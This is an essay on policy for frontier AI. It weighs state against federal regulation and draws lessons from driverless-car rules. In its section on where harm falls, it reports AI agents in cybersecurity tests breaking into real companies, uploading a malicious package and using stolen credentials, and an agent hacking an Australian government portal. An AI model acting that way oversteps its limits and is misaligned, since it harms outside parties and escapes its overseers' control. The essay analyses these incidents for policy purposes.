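Colorado may be a better example of a race to the bottom. In May 2024 it passed SB 24-205, the first broad state law against discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. It would have required developers of these systems and companies using them to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The companies using them would also have had to assess the systems' effects regularly. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill but worried publicly about its effect on the technology industry, and asked legislators to improve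 it before it was due to take effect in February 2026.

Colorado's legislators could not agree on changes to the state's AI law, and in August 2025 they delayed it until the end of June 2026. In May 2026 they replaced it with a narrower law, SB 26-189, which is due to take effect in January 2027. The new law drops the duty of care and the assessments, and relies mainly on telling people when AI has affected a decision and letting them challenge it.

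Other states had declined to follow Colorado. The sponsor of HB 149 in Texas had first proposed a bill with similar duties, then removed most of those that applied to private companies. Virginia's governor vetoed a comparable bill in March 2025, saying it would harm job creation and business investment. This left Colorado with stricter rules than its rivals. Colorado then relaxed its rules while none of those states tightened theirs to match, which is the pattern that a race to the bottom predicts.

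The evidence that competition between states caused Colorado's retreat is incomplete. Polis worried about the industry in general and did not name a state that was drawing companies away. Businesses lobbied hard against the cost of complying, and the federal government was also attacking the law. Competition probably added to the pressure on Colorado, but the state might have retreated without it.

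## Federal rules as a floor or a ceiling

A federal floor sets a minimum that every state must meet and lets any state be stricter. No such floor existed when Colorado retreated from its AI law. A federal ceiling stops states from being stricter than the federal rule. Congress can impose both at once by making a single national rule exclusive.

The made-up game between states A and B shows how much the choice between a floor and a ceiling matters. When lax rules caused 12 units of harm and 9 of them fell on the other state, both states chose lax rules and ended at −7. A federal floor at the strict level would leave each with 5, while a ceiling at the lax level would leave each at −7. When all 12 units fell on the state with the lax rules, both states chose strict rules and earned 5 each, but the ceiling would force both down to −7.

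If Congress bars state rules without replacing them, it in effect sets a ceiling at zero. States can then no longer undercut one another, but only because they have no rules left to weaken.

### The driverless-car bills of 2017

Congress came close to setting such a ceiling for driverless cars. The SELF DRIVE Act, which the House passed by voice vote in September 2017, would have barred states from regulating the design, construction or performance of highly automated vehicles unless their rule was identical to a federal standard, and no federal standard for automated driving existed. States would have kept control of licensing, registration, insurance and traffic law, as long as they didn't use those powers to unreasonably restrict a car's design or performance.

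The Senate's version, the AV START Act, passed committee that October. Companies would have sent NHTSA reports on subjects such as cybersecurity, crashworthiness and data recording, but neither bill would have let NHTSA keep a car off the road until it had reviewed the company's documents. States could not have regulated performance on the subjects in the Senate bill's reports, so California's rule that deployed cars carry a crash recorder would have been vulnerable to preemption. California's testing permits might have survived as a form of licensing, though developers could have challenged the more technical conditions.

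Several Democratic senators blocked a quick vote on the bill because they objected to displacing state rules before federal ones existed, and to arbitration clauses that could keep injured people out of court. The Tempe crash in March 2018 made the bill harder to defend. At the end of that year, its sponsors tried to attach a revised version to other legislation but failed.

Congress does not appear to have passed a general AV law since. A House subcommittee took up a new SELF DRIVE Act early in 2026. Like the 2017 bill, it would limit what states can require of a car's performance. But it would also make companies prepare a safety case, so states would give up their rules in exchange for more substantial federal requirements than those proposed in 2017. The bill would let a company exempt up to 90,000 vehicles a year from federal standards, up from 2,500.

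### Moratoriums and a litigation task force

The first serious attempt to preempt state AI laws included no federal standard. In 2025 Republicans added a ten-year moratorium to a budget bill. It would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that "limit," "restrict," or "regulate" AI models and systems, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Negotiators shortened it to five years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. If the moratorium had passed, California could still have signed SB 53, which was then a bill, but could not have enforced it.

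Supporters tried again that winter to block state AI laws, this time through the annual defence bill. Republican leaders dropped the idea after opposition from state lawmakers, parents, unions and faith leaders (*Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*).

President Trump then acted alone, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, on the grounds that the laws burdened interstate commerce, conflicted with federal rules or were otherwise unlawful. The order also told the Commerce Department to list the state laws that the department considered onerous, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from those states. A president can't repeal a state law, so the order depended on judges ruling against the laws or states giving way to avoid a fight.

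The order criticised Colorado's discrimination law by name. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a suit that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had brought against the law, and Colorado's legislators replaced it the next month. The federal government does not appear to have sued over SB 53 or its counterparts in New York and Illinois. Those laws would be harder to challenge in one respect, because they mostly require companies to disclose what they do and don't tell them how to build a model.

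### Three years without state rules on development

In June 2026 two members of the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, proposed a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The draft would create federal duties for frontier developers. In exchange, for three years no state could enforce a law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". States could still enforce general laws and laws about what happens once a model is on the market.

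The federal duties resemble SB 53's, and some of the wording is almost identical. In two respects they go further:

- Auditors licensed by the federal government would check large developers every six months, and would judge whether their safety measures were adequate. Illinois's auditors only check whether a company has kept its own promises.
- Companies would have to report a failure of a model's safeguards even if nobody was hurt. That would probably have covered the Hugging Face hack, which fell outside SB 53.

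However, the draft left out reports of models that deceive their developers, and its normal reporting deadline was 15 days, compared with 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

Trahan's office said the three states' frontier laws would be "federalized", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft did not distinguish this from preemption. If only those laws were at stake, exchanging them for the federal framework would be quite good for safety. But Bullock, a legal researcher, thought the preemption clause reached much further. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but concluded that it would do more harm than good as written.

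States can regulate development without mentioning it. For example, a company might have to retrain its model to comply with a state ban on chatbots that encourage children to harm themselves, even though the ban looks like a rule about products on the market. Bullock expects courts to judge a law by what it does rather than how it is phrased. The Supreme Court did this when California banned the sale of meat from inhumanely treated pigs. It held that the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operate, which only the federal government could do. By that reasoning, the draft would also displace parts of Texas's general AI law and Colorado's replacement law, and perhaps many child safety laws.

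### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, which supports the bill, notes that the preemption clause in the June draft had drawn substantial criticism. The new preemption clause, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reports. States could still protect minors, apply their general laws, and regulate businesses that use AI. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of laws the clause targets.

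The narrower clause has no end date. It also has some gaps that matter for safety.

One is that large developers would not have to publish a federal safety framework until a year after the bill became law, but the preemption clause has no such delay. For most of that year, California apparently couldn't enforce its own framework requirement, and no federal one would apply.

*Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out that the preemption does not depend on the federal duties staying in force. If a court struck down the disclosure requirements, states would still be unable to impose their own, which could make the gap permanent. Adding one sentence that ends the preemption if the federal duties are struck down could fix this.

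The clause also applies only to laws that impose "new substantive obligations", and the bill doesn't define "new". California could argue that SB 53 imposes no new obligations because it was already in force. The sponsors evidently intend the clause to cover SB 53, but courts usually give more weight to a statute's words than to a summary from one sponsor's office.

The proposals that California's agencies published in November 2026 include a state safety standard and a power to order a shutdown. Both seem to fall outside the three subjects, so California might be able to adopt them. But the bill bars states from requiring new incident reports or assessments by anyone other than the developer, so California could end up setting a safety standard with no reliable way to find out whether companies met it. State whistleblower protections would apparently survive. They would be important because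 the bill itself gives employees no route to report violations, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

In exchange, the federal government would get powers that no state has. The largest developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would need continuing assessments by a licensed auditor. The auditor would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, a vague test but one that SB 53 lacks. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary could suspend its development, release or internal use. A first order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewals. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day.

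States would still have a role in enforcement. Their attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports and sue companies that broke the rules. The reports would give officials in states with no frontier law of their own more information than they have now.

The bill went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action as of early September.

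### Trahan's revisions and the rival proposals

On 19 November 2026 Trahan proposed revisions that would keep stronger state laws, which would turn much of the bill's ceiling into a floor. Somebody would still have to decide which laws are stronger. A 72-hour deadline for incident reports is stricter than a 15-day one, but a state law might have a shorter deadline and a narrower definition of an incident. A court could compare the laws as a whole or clause by clause.

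In the Senate, the majority leader, John Thune, was negotiating a different bill with the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The draft would impose a duty of care requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some unsafe models, and companies could challenge a block in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws, but the negotiators had published no text by mid-September, so its effect on SB 53 was impossible to judge.

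Anthropic circulated its own bill privately in Congress until Politico published it in October. Under the bill, the government could block a model only by proving to a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and auditors would not need a licence. The bill would also override some state laws. After safety advocates complained, Anthropic conceded that the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

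| Proposal | Effect on SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws |
|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | No enforcement for ten years, later cut to five, with no federal standard |
| Obernolte and Trahan's draft, June 2026 | Displaced for three years, along with other state rules on developing models |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Main duties displaced permanently |
| Trahan's revisions, November 2026 | Stronger state laws stay |
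| Senate draft, September 2026 | Overridden, to an extent not yet published |
| Anthropic's bill, October 2026 | Some state laws overridden; wording to be rewritten |

### The case for one national rule

Supporters of preemption talk most about the cost of complying with many different state laws. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a Cato Institute commentary on Senator Maria Cantwell's separate framework, Londono (2026) argues that a federal law must be preemptive because a patchwork is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Obernolte's office, likewise presents a uniform standard as the way to avoid a patchwork.

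This isn't yet much of a problem for frontier safety, because the three state laws are so alike. The argument would be stronger if California adopted its November proposals and other states responded with different ones. It is also stronger for AI laws on hiring, chatbots and health care, which vary more and affect smaller companies.

A better argument for federal rules is that states may be unable to oversee AI companies well. Bullock doubts that Illinois can run a demanding audit programme for companies based elsewhere. The companies pay their auditors, and the state has no explicit power to write rules on conflicts of interest, so auditors may compete to be the least demanding. Bullock also notes that xAI can satisfy SB 53 with a minimal, general account of its safety practices. The Commerce Department could set a minimum quality for these documents, and only the federal government has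 the resources and legal authority to deal with a threat to national security. Bullock wants it to start building the expertise for this now, since it can't do so during a crisis.

States could also undercut one another. New York dropped its ban on releasing dangerous models to match California, and a model that either state fails to restrain could hurt people in all fifty. Even sceptics of the race to the bottom accept federal rules for harms that spill across state lines in this way.

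Only the argument about the burden of complying with different state laws requires a federal ceiling, which would bar states from setting stricter rules. A federal floor would stop states from setting weaker rules, and the federal government could hire experts and test models while Illinois kept its audits. Congress could also let states choose between the federal rule and California's, as it did for car exhaust, so that companies faced at most two standards.

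### The case for leaving room for the states

States have acted much faster than Congress. California, New York and Illinois passed frontier laws within about a year, while Congress has debated driverless cars since 2017 and AI for several years without settling national safety rules for either. Bullock fears that Congress would be just as slow to lift any ceiling it set, and might leave the rules of 2026 in place as models became more dangerous. The three-year limit in the June draft would have eased that problem, but the ceiling would still have held states back during the years when Bullock expects them to pass more ambitious laws.

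The history of driverless car regulation supports this worry. If the SELF DRIVE Act had become law in 2017, states would have been waiting for performance standards that NHTSA still had not written two years later. California would have had a much weaker legal basis for the safety cases it began to require in 2026. The bill might have pushed NHTSA to move faster, but its deadlines would not have guaranteed good rules.

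A federal AI regulator could be slow as well. Bullock observes that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, whose department would run the new system, has generally been sceptical about AI safety. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected in a statement quoted by Roll Call that the June draft would make today's state laws a "federal ceiling" instead of a floor. However, his group accepts a narrow and conditional form of preemption in a set of principles for federal law.

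States can also try ideas that Congress later borrows. CSIS calls them "laboratories of democracy", and the June draft supports that description because it borrows from SB 53 almost word for word. But states have experimented less than the phrase suggests, since New York and Illinois copied even California's flawed definition of a safety incident. Illinois's audits are a real experiment, but they don't begin until 2028, and the FRONTIER Act as introduced could end them before they produce any results.

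The federal government has meanwhile started to control some releases without a new statute. An executive order in June 2026 set up voluntary testing, led by the National Security Agency, of frontier models' ability to carry out cyberattacks before they are released. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to stop foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from everyone. Bullock calls this a de facto licensing regime. It didn't displace any state law, but it gives states less reason to test models for hacking ability. State laws remain useful for making companies publish their safety plans and submit to outside audits, which a voluntary federal scheme can't require. Those are two of the three subjects that the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would stop states from regulating.

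## How far cars are a guide to frontier models

Lessons from driverless cars apply to frontier models only where states and developers face similar choices. Some car cases depended on whether a company could move its tests elsewhere, and others on who got hurt, whether officials found out, and how much a company had to prove before it removed the safety driver. Frontier models differ from cars on all of these points, and the differences don't all support the same policy.

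### What ties a developer to a state

Uber avoided California's testing rules in 2016 by trucking its cars to Arizona. Whether a frontier developer could do something similar depends on the wording of each state's law.

SB 53's definition of a frontier developer doesn't depend on where the company has its offices, chips or customers. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, the term covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above the computing threshold. Read literally, the law applies to a developer in Texas that has never dealt with a Californian.

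The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, so a company that trains a model in Texas and sells it to New Yorkers must still comply. But the law applies to each model separately, so it would not cover a research model that only the company's Texas staff used.

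The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* does not limit its main duties by location. It separately bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in Illinois unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee.

| What the developer does | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves its offices and training to Texas but still sells the model in the state | Applies | Applies | Applies |
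| Sells some models in the state but uses another only inside a Texas laboratory | Text applies to both | Does not apply to the laboratory model | Text of the main duties applies to both |
| Neither works nor sells in the state | Text applies, but a court might not enforce it | Does not apply | No filing needed; a court might not enforce the rest |

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) said it was unclear whether any developer would be covered by only one of the California and New York laws. Companies that sell their models nationwide are probably covered by both. Moving offices or training therefore doesn't free a developer from these laws. This makes Uber's exit a poor guide to what companies will do with models they sell, but a better guide to what they might do with research.

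However, states have less power over the AI developers their laws cover than over driverless car companies. None of the three laws lets officials suspend a model as California suspended Cruise's permits. The maximum fine for a violation of SB 53 is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company in the large category, and the penalty clause doesn't mention smaller frontier developers at all. An earlier version of the Illinois bill set a fine that would be negligible for a large developer, at $1,000 a day for operating without a disclosure statement.

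### What the Constitution allows

The main constitutional limit on these laws is the dormant Commerce Clause, which courts have inferred from Congress's power over trade between the states. Companies used to argue that a state law was invalid if its practical effect was to control business in other states. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023).

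California voters had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of pigs kept in very tight pens. This was a different law from the slaughterhouse rule that the Court had struck down in 2012. Nearly all the pork that Californians eat comes from other states, so farmers elsewhere would have to rebuild their barns or give up a large market. All nine justices agreed that such effects outside California did not automatically make the law invalid. The farmers also wanted to argue that the burden on trade outweighed the benefits to California, but the Court ruled five to four that they could not go on with that claim. Most of the justices nevertheless accepted that this kind of balancing could still defeat a law in another case.

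The Court also left older limits in place. A state may not favour its own businesses over out-of-state ones, or directly regulate deals made wholly elsewhere by people with no connection to the state.

The frontier laws treat local and outside developers alike, so they probably don't discriminate. A rule about how a company trained a model that it sells in California also looks much like the pork rule, which governed how farmers raised pigs whose meat was sold there. California would have a weaker case for regulating a research model that never leaves a Texas laboratory, because that would be closer to telling an Iowa farmer how to raise pigs whose meat stays in Iowa.

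SB 53 is open to legal challenge on this point because it requires a developer's safety framework to address models used only inside the company. A court could avoid the conflict by reading the law narrowly, since California's courts generally presume that state statutes don't govern conduct wholly outside the state. The law would then survive, but it wouldn't cover research done outside California, including the recursive self-improvement that state agencies have proposed to cap.

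### Where the harm falls

Uber's test car killed someone on a street in Arizona, which had invited the company to test there, and the state's governor had to respond. Two sets of AI incidents in 2026 affected people who had no such connection to the developer's home state.

In the first, Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives these details:

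- One model broke into a company that shared its name with the test's fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.
- Another uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, where it stayed for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used stolen credentials to get further into that company's systems.
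- A third model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems in January.

In the second case, an OpenAI agent hacked Australia's Medicare Statistics Portal in June and gained access to public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). The portal belongs to a foreign government, whose citizens have no vote in California or elsewhere in the United States.

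In the hypothetical game between two states, each chose lax rules when only a quarter of the harm fell within its borders. If a catastrophe hurt Americans in proportion to population, California would bear about 12% of the harm, New York about 6% and Illinois about 4%. By that reasoning, all three should have left frontier models unregulated, but all three passed laws. The main reason is probably that the laws put so little business at risk. Developers need customers in these states, so a state has much less to gain from lax rules than Arizona did.

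If the rules affect where a company does its research, a state could win laboratories and well-paid jobs by being lax, while people elsewhere bore most of the risk. Arizona also competed mainly for testing, but its own residents shared the roads with the driverless cars, so it had more reason to be careful than a state competing for AI laboratories would have.

Federal minimum standards would make up for states' neglect of one another's residents, but not of Australians, because Congress has little more reason than California to consider harm abroad. These incidents show where harm can occur, but the damage was small compared with the catastrophes the state laws address, so they don't show how severe it could be.

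### Who finds out

A serious car crash leaves a damaged vehicle in the street and usually brings the police, so officials know there is something to ask about. They can still miss something important, as California officials did when Cruise failed to mention that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

The first two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic found them by reviewing old test records after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, and it didn't find the January incident until August. OpenAI took months to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, according to *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI* (Kobie, 2026). *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and texts that also point to delays in Canberra, so OpenAI may not have been responsible for all the lost time.

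State reporting deadlines do little about this. California's deadline runs from when a developer discovers a critical safety incident, and those in New York and Illinois run from when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. A company that doesn't search its records could therefore leave an incident in them for seven months without missing a deadline. A company that searches carefully will have more to report, much as a cautious car company had more disengagements.

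The 2026 incidents probably wouldn't have met the laws' narrow definition of a critical safety incident anyway. Nobody reported a death or injury, and Anthropic said it found no attempt at concealment in its four cases.

A duty to keep records of what AI agents do, and to search them on a fixed schedule, would be a closer equivalent to a car's crash recorder. The state laws require large developers to describe how they identify incidents, but let them choose the method.

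Whistleblowers could fill some of the gap. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. An engineer on another team who discovered a break-in would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Someone at an outside testing company probably would too, even though Anthropic's incidents all happened in tests that an outside partner had built.

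Audits could help too, but legislators have been reluctant to require them. CSIS found that California's legislators added an outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. Illinois requires a yearly audit. Auditors may see any material they reasonably need, though a developer can make them read it on its premises and forbid them to take notes. They check compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks and transparency, which doesn't contain the duty to report incidents. An auditor would therefore check the company's process for finding incidents but wouldn't necessarily look for unreported ones. Under the enacted text, neither the audits nor the duty to publish a framework begins until January 2028.

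The public will learn less about AI incidents than it did about AV crashes, because all three states exempt incident reports from public records law and will publish only anonymised summaries. New York's office may pass reports to other governments at its discretion. California may send them to its legislature and governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies", which probably means California's own agencies.

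### Permission in stages

California lets an AV company remove the safety driver, and later charge for rides, only after it has driven the required number of miles. Frontier developers often work in stages too. They train a model, test it in a closed environment, let their own staff use it, give it to outside testers and then release it. A state could require a permit at some of these stages, but it would need something to measure in place of miles.

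Test miles are useful because they resemble the miles the car will later drive for customers. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent to a test mile might be a supervised task, with a record of how often a person had to stop the agent. Suppose a state required 50,000 such tasks and a developer completed them without a serious failure. The true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 6 in 100,000. If customers gave the agent a million tasks a day, that rate would mean 60 serious failures a day.

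A car company with a similar record would add vehicles gradually, so officials could catch problems while its fleet was small. An AI developer can offer a model to millions of people at once. Limits on growth may therefore matter more than the number of test tasks. A state could cap the number of users at first, or bar the model from making payments or running code on outside systems until it had a longer record.

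Counting tasks would also miss the rarest and worst dangers. A model might complete 50,000 ordinary tasks perfectly and still help the one user who wanted to build a biological weapon. Testing for this danger takes experts who deliberately try to get dangerous help from the model, which is more like a crash test than a mileage requirement. A developer could also pad its record with easy tasks, just as a car company could add miles by driving around an empty block at night.

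Tests need rules of their own, because Anthropic's incidents all happened during testing. A safety driver is supposed to protect other people from a test car, while in a cybersecurity test that protection comes largely from keeping the model off the internet. An inspector could check whether a test machine can reach the internet without evaluating the model, so this check may be the most practical place for a state to start.

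Later stages would require much more expertise. Phillips-Robins and Singer question whether California and New York have the capacity to enforce even their present laws. Neither law sets out how officials should analyse the reports they receive. The reports go to an emergency services office in California, a financial regulator in New York and an emergency management agency in Illinois. New York and Illinois can charge developers for the cost of running their schemes, which could pay for specialists, but California's SB 53 includes no such fee.

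States could also draw on federal expertise. CSIS notes that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to test models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. But a state permit that relied on those tests would depend on the federal government sharing its results and on companies continuing to take part.

Utah already uses staged permission for AI prescriptions. This is much easier than staging permission for a general-purpose model, because a doctor can review each prescription and say whether it was right, but nobody can review everything such a model might do.

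### Objections on both sides

The best objection to using cars as a guide is that car regulators could learn from accidents. Pennsylvania, for example, wrote its guidance with the Tempe death in mind. The frontier laws are meant to prevent catastrophes, and no state should plan to wait for one before working out its rules. Frontier models also have no human baseline, whereas Waymo's crash rate can be compared with that of human drivers. California could take Cruise's driverless cars off the road, but a developer that has published a model for anyone to download can't get the copies back.

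These are strong reasons not to copy AV rules directly. They also count against Arizona's approach more than California's, because trial and error works badly when an error could be enormous or go unnoticed.

The comparison is still useful, because much of what went wrong in Tempe had little to do with cars. An AI developer could also remove a safeguard to speed up its testing, or fail to check that the staff who monitor its tests follow the rules. Aviation and medicine may offer better models for approving a dangerous product, but federal agencies handle most approvals in those fields, so neither offers much evidence about states that compete for the companies they regulate.
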